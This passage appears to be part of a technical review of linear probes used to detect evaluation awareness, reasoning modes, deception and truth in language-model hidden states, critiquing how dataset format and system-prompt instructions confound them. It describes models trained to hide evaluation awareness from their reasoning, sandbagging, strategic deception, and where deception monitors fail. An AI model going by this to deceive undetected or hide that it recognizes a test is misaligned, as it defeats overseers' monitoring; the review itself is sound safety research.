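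The MuTual cell, which Devbunova describes as a proxy for a casual evaluation, is especially doubtful. MuTual tests reasoning about whole dialogues, but these prompts contain only the first turn, which gives little sign that anyone is testing the model. The 100% score therefore probably reflects something else. MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the two cells in the standard contrast.

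The test set can't show whether the probe relies on features of the source, because it's a 20% sample of the same four cells. Any feature that identifies a source in the training data also identifies it in the test data. The paper also doesn't mention keeping each ShareGPT message and its rewrite on the same side of the split. If they were on different sides, the probe could recognize a test prompt's content from training.

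Such shortcuts are easy to learn because each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. If the four cells form tight, well-separated clusters, a linear probe can often learn any assignment of labels to them. A useful control would give one label to the exam questions and original ShareGPT messages, and the other to the MuTual lines and rewritten messages. This grouping matches no obvious property, so if a probe learned it as easily as the context labels, the paired probe's success would be weak evidence that the model represents context.

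Devbunova tested both probes on new sources, using 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for safety testing. Both probes classified 0% of them as "evaluation". Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. We would also expect this result if the paired probe had learned to recognize its training sources, although the model may just not treat a harmful request as a test.

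By contrast, Devbunova reports that the probes in the earlier *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* consistently flagged prompts from safety benchmarks as evaluations. That study used a different model and trained its probes on different contrasts. Two probes with the same name can therefore give opposite results on similar prompts, so the name doesn't reliably indicate what a probe measures.

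### Directions from matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two inputs that are the same except for the words that carry the property. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. Both members of a pair present the same task, but one has a framing such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other has "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The probe's direction is the average difference between their last-token states:

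v = (1/16) Σ [h(deployment version) − h(evaluation version)]

Anything that contributes equally to both states cancels out. The pairs contain no benchmark questions, so the direction can't simply reflect an association between evaluations and lettered options.

Heidari and colleagues tested the direction on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. They repeated the test ten times with new samples. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters.

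This is a better way to build a probe than the two-cell contrast, but the test is still confounded because MASK and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length, as the paper acknowledges. In the four-cell example, the direction (0, 0.1) does not depend on context but still has an AUROC of 1 on the two usual cells. A direction from matched pairs can likewise separate two datasets if it happens to overlap with a difference in their style.

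As a control, Heidari and colleagues tried random directions, which had an average AUROC of about 0.5. That average would be about 0.5 in any case, because a random direction is as likely as its opposite and the AUROCs of two opposite directions add up to 1. The spread around the average is more informative, and they report that it was narrow. This makes it unlikely that a random direction would separate the datasets, but it doesn't rule out a direction that responds to style.

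The results were also less consistent across layers than the best-layer figures suggest. AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron, the direction worked at the last token only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged its scores over all prompt tokens, AUROC in the middle layers was about 0.3, so the direction still separated the datasets but ranked them in reverse order. They had set a threshold using GSM8K and TruthfulQA as the evaluation prompts, and the threshold's orientation was reversed for MASK. A direction that measured evaluation awareness should put recognized evaluations on the same side whichever benchmark they come from.

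In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) provide a way to test a probe within a single dataset. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognizes an evaluation, while suppressing any mention of this in its reasoning. The symbol gives each prompt its own label, so the researchers could check whether a probe predicts the symbol among prompts that all come from the same source.

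They tried several directions from contrasting prompts, including one from Hua and colleagues' work. They built these directions on the original model, which didn't use the symbol, and applied them to the trained model. The table gives AUROC at the assistant header for the Hua direction and for the best of the ten linear probes they trained on reasoning traces in which the original model mentioned a test.

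| Prompts | Direction from contrasting prompts | Probe from reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The direction from contrasting prompts was no better than guessing on three of the four datasets. Its success on the fourth, BBH, reflects another format confound. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. At the start of the model's reasoning, the same direction scored 0.427 on BBH.

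This fits the suspicion that such directions separate benchmarks from chats partly by their style, but it doesn't directly test Heidari and colleagues' result, because the model is different and training it to use the symbol may have changed where it encodes evaluation. The direction still affected the behaviour when Donnelly and colleagues added it to the hidden states, raising the share of HarmBench answers with the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8%. Heidari and colleagues also found that adding their direction could make models mention being tested more often, even though its scores hardly predicted which prompts would produce these remarks.

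Donnelly and colleagues found that when a system prompt identified their model as one of those that use the § symbol, the model added it to 99.7% of MMLU answers but only 5.0% of HarmBench answers. They attribute the high rates partly to structured answer formats, which the original model also recognized as signs of a test. Rewriting a chat message as an exam item may therefore change both its layout and whether a model infers that it is being tested. If so, some of the 94.5% that Devbunova counted as errors could be correct descriptions of what the model had inferred.

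The format can still appear without recognition. When the system prompt stated that the interaction wasn't an evaluation, the model used the symbol in only 0.1% of MMLU answers, although the questions had the same layout. A probe that detected layout would have misclassified nearly all of these answers.

### Three benchmarks for three kinds of reasoning

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines a confound between reasoning mode and data source. Deduction derives what must follow from given premises, induction generalizes from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. To find out whether a model represents these modes differently, a researcher might collect a benchmark for each and train a probe to tell the modes apart.

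Sahoo and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B and 750 problems:

| Reasoning mode | Benchmark | Problems | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0, logic problems with a passage | 250 | 4 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge, school science questions | 250 | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI, explanations for pairs of observations | 250 | 2 |

All the problems used the same general prompt, and the probe read the last input token. In five-fold cross-validation, it identified the mode with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels divide the problems identically.

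Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of format. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, to predict each hidden state from the problem's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from the state and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation between the modes came entirely from format.

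In another check, they left out αNLI and compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options. Accuracy stayed near 100%, which suggests that the number of options is not the main explanation. The two benchmarks still differ in many other ways, including topic, vocabulary and the use of a passage. They also report that a classifier using only the number of options scored 33.3%, but that figure looks wrong. Two options always mean αNLI, and guessing "LogiQA" for every problem with four options would be right half the time, so accuracy should be 66.7%.

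### Why the regression had to reach chance

The fall to 33.5% follows from the regression itself. Let h_i be the hidden state for problem i, s(i) its source and y(i) its reasoning mode. Ordinary least squares with source as the only predictor chooses one vector g_s for each source to minimize

Σ |h_i − g_s(i)|²

The best g_s is the average state of the problems from source s. Since each mode has its own source, this is also the average state for that mode, which we can write as μ_y. The residual is therefore

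r_i = h_i − μ_y(i)

and the residuals for every mode average to zero. A linear probe with weights w and constant b then has the same average score for all the modes:

average of (w · r_i + b) = w · 0 + b = b

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, proves that when every class has the same average hidden state, no linear probe can have a lower loss than one that ignores its input. The proof covers every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. For a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is at least as large as the loss at their average, so replacing each example's score with the average for its class can't increase the loss. If the classes have the same average hidden state, a linear probe's average score is also the same for every class, so a probe that gives every input that score does at least as well.

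The other two predictors don't change this. The number of options depends only on the source, so it adds nothing. Response length can remove some variation within each mode, but the residuals from ordinary least squares still average to zero for every source. Ridge regression leaves small differences between the source averages because it shrinks the coefficients. With 250 problems per source and a penalty of 1, it would retain about 0.4% of the original differences, ignoring response length.

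The same argument would apply to labels that have nothing to do with reasoning. If the three datasets had been in French, Swahili and Japanese, a probe for language would have scored about 100% before the regression and about 33% after it. That drop wouldn't show that the model doesn't represent which language it is reading. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out source may have removed genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and response length, but regressing out the number of options would still remove the difference between αNLI and the average of the other two benchmarks.

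A probe can partly separate two classes even when their average scores are equal. Suppose one class has probe scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the other has −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both average zero, but a threshold at 0 classifies 75% of the examples correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't force AUROC to 0.5, and in this example it is 0.56. However, ordinary logistic regression wouldn't find such a probe, because it minimizes a convex loss.

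*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes removing a concept from the whole dataset from removing it separately among examples with the same task label. The second would subtract only the differences between sources within one reasoning mode. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, each mode has a single source, so there would be nothing to subtract and accuracy would stay at 100%. The choice of procedure would then determine whether the modes seemed to be entirely format or not format at all, and there is no way to tell from the data which conclusion is right.

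Sahoo and colleagues offer two other kinds of evidence that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. They compared its written reasoning with a description of each mode, and the closest description was that of the intended mode in 42.5% of cases. They call this only slightly above the 33.3% expected by chance, but with 750 problems the difference is about five standard errors. The match rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how well their descriptions capture the modes.

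They also added the difference between two modes' average states to the model's hidden states, to see whether it would solve problems it had got wrong. It solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same size, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. This test used at most 15 problems, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The probing results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Because each reasoning mode comes from its own source in this design, neither the probe's 100% accuracy nor its fall to chance is evidence about whether the model represents reasoning modes.

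### Designs that can separate format from the property

Regression can separate context from layout when each context appears in both layouts. In the four-cell example, with equal numbers in each cell, the average state is (0, 3) for benchmark layouts and (0, −3) for casual ones. Subtracting these averages leaves (1, 0) for every evaluation prompt and (−1, 0) for every deployment prompt, which removes the effect of layout and keeps that of context. With only the two usual cells, the same subtraction leaves (0, 0) for every prompt. Per-template centring fails in the same way when each template has only one label.

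The cells can differ in size. Suppose that 90% of evaluation prompts have a benchmark layout and 90% of deployment prompts have a casual one. The correlation r between context and layout is then 0.8. The subtraction leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the gap between the average evaluation and deployment states along the first coordinate. Here that fraction is 36%, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.72. The property becomes harder to detect as r approaches 1, and at r = 1 the gap disappears.

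The source of the examples also has to be crossed with the property being probed. For reasoning modes, this would mean finding deductive, inductive and abductive problems within the same benchmark, or writing all three in the same format with similar vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues recommend both. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes reducing differences in source by having one language model write all the examples from the same prompt. Separate classifiers, checked against hand-labelled examples, then assign the labels. The paper warns that subtle patterns may still reveal the label, for instance if texts about one concept tend to use certain words.

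Matched pairs hold format and source constant by changing only the words that express the property. Those words can also be a confound, particularly when they give an instruction or identify the speaker. The test data must be matched too, because even a good direction can score well for the wrong reason on two datasets that differ in style.

Testing on held-out formats is the unseen-template test from earlier, with both labels present in every format. In the four-cell example, a probe trained on the two benchmark cells has the direction (1, 3) − (−1, 3) = (2, 0). It classifies both casual cells correctly because it doesn't use layout, which never varied during training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) applies this idea to vision models. It trains a probe for objects' positions on generated images in one visual style and tests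 it on the same arrangements in another.

A probe that passes this test can't have depended only on features of the training format. Failure is harder to interpret because the new format, like template C, may only have changed where the model encodes the property.

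## When an instruction supplies the label

The benchmark designs in the previous section tied format to the label by accident, but some experiments do this on purpose. They use an instruction pair, which is two opposed instructions such as "be honest" and "be deceptive". The researcher puts the same sentence in the assistant's turn under each instruction and trains a probe to recognize which instruction was present.

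Instruction pairs let researchers generate any number of labelled examples without determining what the model takes to be true or whether it was trying to mislead, both of which they would otherwise need to know to label a reply as deceptive. Researchers disagree about whether a probe trained on these examples detects deception or only the instruction to deceive.

### One sentence under two system prompts

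The best-known example is the main probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. According to von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, its training sentences are true scientific facts from a dataset that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. The setup is nearly identical to that of Zou and colleagues, with "dishonest" in place of "untruthful". Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reproduce the two system prompts and use this example sentence:

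| Label | System prompt | Assistant's turn | Part the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world. | The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. | The blue whale is the |
| Deceptive | Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world. | The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. | The blue whale is the |

Because the researchers insert the sentence instead of having the model write it, even the examples labelled deceptive contain a true statement. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of each response token except the last five.

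The better reason to drop the last tokens is that by the end of a true sentence, a model under the dishonest prompt has already failed to lie, whereas after "The blue whale is the" it could still be about to. Natarajan and colleagues instead explain that the cut removes the words that settle whether the sentence is true, which forces the probe to rely on the effect of the system prompt. But each sentence appears under both prompts, so its truth couldn't help predict the label anyway.

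The decomposition from earlier shows what such a probe learns. Both classes contain the same sentences, so the content effects cancel, and the interactions average to zero over the sentences. The difference between the average states of the two classes is therefore

average(deceptive) − average(honest) = a_deceptive − a_honest

This is the difference between two template offsets, which per-template centring removes. Logistic regression may find a somewhat different direction, but every difference between the hidden states still comes from the system prompt, because the tokens it reads are the same in both classes.

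Even so, the probe transferred well from these simple sentences to more realistic scenarios, including a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives its AUROC on strategic deception as 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves warned that the probe depends partly on whether the scenario is about deception, not only on whether the reply is deceptive.

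### How much depends on the prompt pair

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompt pairs, training facts, layers and selections of response tokens. They scored the probes on 50 examples from each of three deception datasets. They ran an ANOVA on the probes' AUROC to find out which choices mattered, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
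|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares depend on the range of options for each choice. The three layers tried on Gemma were 20, 25 and 31 out of 42, and adding the earliest layers might well have raised the share for layer. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs covering 16 kinds of deception, 34 ways of phrasing the honest–dishonest contrast, and seven controls about harmless behaviour such as joking. If the 2,000 probes included the controls, the controls' poor scores would have increased the share for the prompt pair.

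The choices of training set and token selection made little difference, even though one training set contained only the model's control tokens and no facts, and one token selection used only the tokens of the chat template. The small shares for these two choices suggest that the probes needed little from the sentence itself, though they don't prove that those two settings worked as well as the others.

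Natarajan and colleagues then compared prompt pairs on ten deception datasets:

| Prompt pair | How they chose it | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Default pair from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | in advance | 0.689 |
| Best single pair | on 150 separate examples from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset | on the test data | 0.797 |

The averages cover a wide range of scores. With the default pair, AUC was 0.984 on a dataset in which the model has to convince the user of something false, and 0.374 on questions from MASK where the model is under pressure to contradict a fact it knows. A pair about giving convenient answers under pressure raised the MASK figure to 0.697. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the low scores don't mean the hidden states lacked a usable signal.

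The 0.797 is an upper bound, as Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge, because they picked the winner for each dataset by its test scores. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUC of 0.70 and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best measured score would then average about 0.77. In the real experiment, the probes shared test examples, so their errors would be correlated and the upward bias would be smaller.

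To check how much of the advantage was luck, they chose the best probe on a random half of each dataset and ranked it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. This shows that some pairs suit some datasets, but the ranking doesn't correct the inflated AUC of 0.797. Reporting the chosen probe's AUC on the second half could have done so. Choosing a probe this way would still require labelled examples of the deception to be detected.

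Natarajan and colleagues used a synthetic check to test whether a researcher who knows the kind of deception in advance can pick a suitable pair. For each of the 16 kinds, they prompted a model to engage in it or not to, in different words from the training prompts. The matching probe beat the default one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with the 3 expected by chance. For evasion, its AUC was 0.999. But instructions supplied the labels here too, so the check shows that a probe can recognize a particular kind of deceptive instruction in new words, not whether matching would help with a model that deceives without being instructed to.

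### When a model told to lie tells the truth

Models don't always obey an instruction to lie, so researchers can separate the instruction from the lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) gave 1,000 factual questions to four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, once with a system prompt asking for honest answers and once with a prompt asking for false ones. The models wrote their own answers, and Kumar ran the probes on the last token of each. AUROC at the best layer was at least 0.998 for all four models.

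However, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct. Kumar scored the probes separately on the cases where the model had lied and those where it had told the truth despite the prompt:

| Model | AUROC, model lied | AUROC, model told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A probe that detected false statements would score about 0.5 in the last column, because it would have to tell correct answers from other correct answers. The wording of the answers doesn't explain the result either. In Kumar's figures, a classifier given only the text scored about 0.55 for the two smaller models and slightly below 0.5 for the two larger ones. The hidden state at the last token can contain information from the system prompt through attention, whatever the answer says.

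Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive "prompt regime", the state of a model working under a deceptive system prompt. That state could be an intention to deceive or something simpler.

### Style shifts and revealing text

If the probes detected a general intention to deceive, they should still work when the style of the answers changes. Kumar had the models give honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet, and applied the probes trained on plain answers. Mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Each test compared honest and deceptive answers in the same style, so the drop means that style interacted with deception and didn't just shift all the scores by the same amount.

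Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The table gives mean AUROC on the four unseen styles. The first column is calculated from Kumar's results for individual styles.

| Model | First experiment, plain training data | Second experiment, plain training data | Second experiment, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
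| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Kumar takes the final scores as proof that the fragility came from narrow training data. But in the second experiment, most of the recovery had already happened with plain training data, and the extra styles added only about 0.06. Kumar had reselected the layer for the 27B model, moving from layer 27 to layer 34, so the choice of layer may have mattered more than the training data. Kumar doesn't explain why the 4B scores also changed.

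The styled examples still contained an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Kumar points out that the extra training could have just produced a more robust detector of that instruction, and that a definitive test would need deception that occurs without any manipulation of the system prompt.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 study, measured how well probes detect bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) without text that gives the behaviour away, such as a system prompt that asks for it or written reasoning that mentions it. Filtering out this text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The study also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluations. The extra training may have altered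 the hidden states in other ways, so the missing text might not account for the whole difference.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar dependence in probes for malicious prompts, whose AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. Because that is far below 0.5, something in the remaining text must still have correlated with the label but shifted the probes' scores in the wrong direction.

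### The argument that probes read the instruction

The case against instruction-pair probes as deception detectors runs as follows:

1. In the training data, the label records which instruction was present, and the two classes differ in nothing else.
2. A deceptive instruction changes several things at once. It introduces a word such as "dishonest", makes deception a topic, assigns the model a role, and may lead it to prepare a lie. All of these go with the label, so the labels can't determine which of them the probe will use.
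3. A test with labels from similar instructions keeps these things together, so a high score doesn't show which one the probe uses.
4. Where the instruction and the lie come apart, the probe follows the instruction.
5. A high score is therefore evidence of a deceptive instruction, or of something that usually comes with one, and not of a lie.

The first premise holds by construction, and the next two follow from the design. Jayabahu calls it "perfect aliasing" when two possible labels agree on every training example, and gives a formula for how often "the deceptive instruction is present" agrees with "the model lied". Let d_honest and d_deceptive be the rates at which the model lies under the two instructions. If each instruction accounts for half of the examples, the labels agree at the rate

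γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

The instruction label and the lying label agree whenever the model obeys, by not lying under the honest instruction or by lying under the deceptive one. If the model always obeys, the rate of agreement, γ, is 1, and we can't tell which label the probe has learned, however much data we collect from these prompts. In Kumar's data, the rate of lying under the deceptive prompt, d_deceptive, was between 0.59 and 0.71. Assuming that the models never lied under the honest prompt, γ was between about 0.80 and 0.86, so a probe that recognized only the instruction would be right about lying about 80% to 86% of the time.

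When the researcher inserts the same sentence under both instructions, the rate of false statements is the same for both. The formula then gives exactly 0.5, and the label contains no information about whether the sentence is false.

Kumar's correct answers and a control that Jayabahu ran with a simple game both support the fourth premise. The system prompt stated a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an instruction told the model to be honest or deceptive about it. Jayabahu inserted replies that named no value, so none could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when the training and test data shared rounds of the game. When neither the rounds nor the wordings of the instructions overlapped, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.95.

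### The reply that probes read intent

Natarajan and colleagues accept that the probes don't detect false statements, but argue that they detect the intention to deceive. A model that has read a deceptive instruction and is halfway through a sentence may well be preparing to mislead. A monitor should catch this even if the lie fails, so on this view Kumar's probes were right to flag the correct answers.

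Their main evidence is that the prompt pair matters far more than the training facts. But changing the pair changes both the instruction and any intention it produces, so the result fits either reading. Some examples fit the intent reading poorly. The default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX's faults from a model instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and encouraged to play down such problems. A probe trained on prompts about stating the truth or its opposite classified that answer as honest.

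The two readings, and the simpler idea that a probe detects false statements, make different predictions about what it should flag:

| Case | Reads the instruction | Reads the intent | Reads falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, and lies | flags | flags | flags |
| Told to lie, but deliberately tells the truth | flags | doesn't | doesn't |
| Told to lie, tries to, but says something true by mistake | flags | flags | doesn't |
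| Not told to lie, but lies | doesn't | flags | flags |
| Not told to lie, makes an honest mistake | doesn't | doesn't | flags |

The correct answers in Kumar's experiment rule out the possibility that the probe detects falsehood, but they don't show whether it detects the instruction to lie or the intent to lie, because some may be deliberate truths and others failed lies. Separating instruction from intent requires models that disobey an instruction to lie, or models that lie without one.

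Jayabahu tried the test with disobedient models. In the game, the model was supposed to tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu held out each of five wordings of the instructions in turn and tested whether the probe could tell obedient from disobedient answers to rivals under the deceptive instruction. Only two wordings produced at least 25 answers of each kind. Their AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080, which don't consistently support any of the readings. Data for this test are hard to get from obedient models. If a model obeys 95% of the time, collecting 25 disobedient answers takes about 500 trials.

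### True and false answers under one prompt

Researchers can also hold the system prompt constant and vary whether the answer is true. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, whose beliefs contradict established facts. In the ordinary test, the false answers came from models with a persona prompt and the true answers from models with a neutral prompt. In the shared-prompt test, they put both the true and the false answers after the persona prompt. The table gives AUROC for their probe and three earlier ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

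| Probe | Source of its training labels | Ordinary test | Shared-prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Follow-up probe of Cooney and colleagues | instruction | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat | true or false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | true or false statements, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 |

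The first two probes could no longer separate true from false answers once the system prompt stopped revealing the label. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored near 0.5, as we'd expect from a detector of either instructions or intent, since the persona prompt is the same for both answers. The true answer is also less likely in that context and doesn't fit the assigned role, which may be why the follow-up probe scored well below chance.

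DolusChat was trained on a large dataset in which the system prompt doesn't predict the label, and its score hardly changed. But a separate test showed that it had learned a different shortcut. Von Klinski and colleagues made the correct answer break a formatting instruction, such as a request for square brackets, while the wrong answer followed it. DolusChat scored 0.032, so it almost always classified the answer that followed the instruction as the honest one.

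Their own probe scored 1.000 on that test. Its training data include questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer. These questions are followed by the wrong answer in one example and the right answer in another, and each example is labelled by whether its answer is true. This separates truth from obedience, as the four-cell design separates context from layout. Because they designed the training data with these confounds in mind, the perfect score shows that the design worked, but it is weaker evidence about confounds they didn't anticipate.

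### Deception without an instruction

When a model lies without being told to, a detector should still work if it tracks intent but fail if it tracks only instructions. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared deception with and without instructions in Llama 3.1 70B. One set of prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive. The other only described a situation with an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether each reply was honest.

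| Probe training | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Uninstructed | 0.918 |
| Uninstructed | Uninstructed | 0.981 |
| Uninstructed | Instructed | 0.999 |

The 0.918 is good evidence for the intent reading, although it comes from the best-performing combination of token positions. The label wasn't easy to predict from the scenarios alone, since a probe trained and tested on the last token of the uninstructed prompts reached only 0.604. The directions for instructed and uninstructed deception had cosine similarities of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, far above the 0.011 expected by chance. They share a component but are about 60 degrees apart. Probes trained on instructed deception also failed to distinguish fabrication from omission in uninstructed replies. They identified 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions, and classified most of the rest as honest.

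Results on a wider range of lies are much worse. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes results on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies written by four open-weight models. On most of its seven datasets, instruction-pair probes had near-chance balanced accuracy at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that they know it. On this dataset, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 at layer 20. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked these lies well, but still flagged none of them at the usual threshold. Some of the failures therefore come from the choice of layer or threshold, and aren't evidence of what the probe detects.

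By contrast, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes only on what they call contextual falsehoods. The probes detected politically motivated falsehoods with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest.

The hardest dataset in Liars' Bench also allows a test on lies and honest replies with identical wording. Llama answered "I do not know the answer." 78 times as a lie and 112 times as an honest denial. Al Zami and colleagues tried directions from deceptive and honest role-play, which also take their labels from system prompts. At the middle layer, their three main role-play directions ranked the lies no better than random directions did on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma they only reached the edge of the random directions' range, and on Mistral one of them exceeded it.

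They also built a direction without any instruction to deceive. They inserted the same denials after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then took the difference between the average hidden states. This direction separated the lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. In this test, recognizing whether the model knows the answer is enough to tell the lies from the honest denials, so the direction may detect knowledge and not an intention to deceive.

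## When the context changes what should be read

A good probe's score should change when the surrounding text changes in a way that is relevant to the property being probed, and stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. So far, this report has mostly covered the second requirement, where a score that changes with the surrounding text suggests a faulty probe.

Which demand applies depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Researchers use "truth probe" for detectors of at least three properties: whether a statement is true, whether the model takes it to be true, and whether the speaker in the text takes it to be true. Suppose the statement is "The bridge is closed", but the bridge is open. The table shows how four changes should affect each probe's score.

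| Change | Example | Truth | Model's belief | Speaker's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | "Is the bridge closed?" becomes "Is the bridge shut?" | stays | stays | stays |
| Relevant premise | "Inspectors found cracks in the bridge today" comes first | stays, because the sentence doesn't close the bridge | rises, if the model treats the premise as evidence | rises, if the speaker accepts the premise |
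| Irrelevant sentence | "Bananas contain potassium" comes first | stays | stays | stays |
| Character with a false view | the speaker is a driver who wrongly thinks the bridge is closed | stays | stays, if the text makes the mistake clear | switches to "true" |

The truth column is different when the text defines the situation. A statement about a story or a described picture is true or false only relative to the description, so even a truth probe's output should depend on that description.

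*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trains probes on ordinary true and false statements and applies them to models' own answers. It suggests that the probes capture what the model believes while answering, which can differ from the truth. It also finds that the probes' outputs predict whether the model will retract the answer.

A model can also represent two viewpoints at once. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) uses short stories whose main character may be mistaken. Linear probes could decode both the character's belief and an all-knowing observer's, although the model's internal states were generally biased towards the observer's. A researcher who wants to probe for only one of these beliefs therefore needs training examples in which the two differ.

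### Premises and hypotheses

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested both demands in one experiment. Each input contains a premise and a hypothesis that the premise supports or contradicts. In the SNLI dataset, the premise and hypothesis describe a picture that isn't given to the model. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet". EntailmentBank covers school science, so the model may already have learned whether the hypothesis is true.

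Each sentence appears inside a frame that calls it "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads the hidden state on that word. The method pairs the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of a hypothesis and combines their scores as CCS does. The models were Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning.

Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses with their premises. At test time, they affirmed the premise, negated it by calling it incorrect, replaced it with random characters or an unrelated premise, or left it out. Their basic quantity is the premise effect:

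PE = p(hypothesis after the affirmed premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

They then defined five error scores. All except SV are multiples of the premise effect.

| Score | What precedes the hypothesis | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| SV | affirmed premise | the probability moves in the wrong direction |
| E1 | random characters | any movement |
| E2 | unrelated premise | any movement |
| E3 | negated premise | movement in the same direction as after the affirmed premise |
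| E4 | negated premise, compared with affirmed | any difference |

E3 and E4 can't both be zero, because they express opposite expectations. E3 should be zero if the model treats the text as true, since a negated premise shouldn't support what the affirmed one supports. E4 should be zero if the model relies on its own assessment of the premise, since it then shouldn't matter whether the text affirms or negates the premise.

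The next table gives results for logistic regression probes on Llama 2 7B, at the layer with the best accuracy. The first four numeric columns are average probabilities.

| Dataset and training inputs | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise negated | No premise | Contradicted, premise affirmed | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, hypotheses alone | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
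| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
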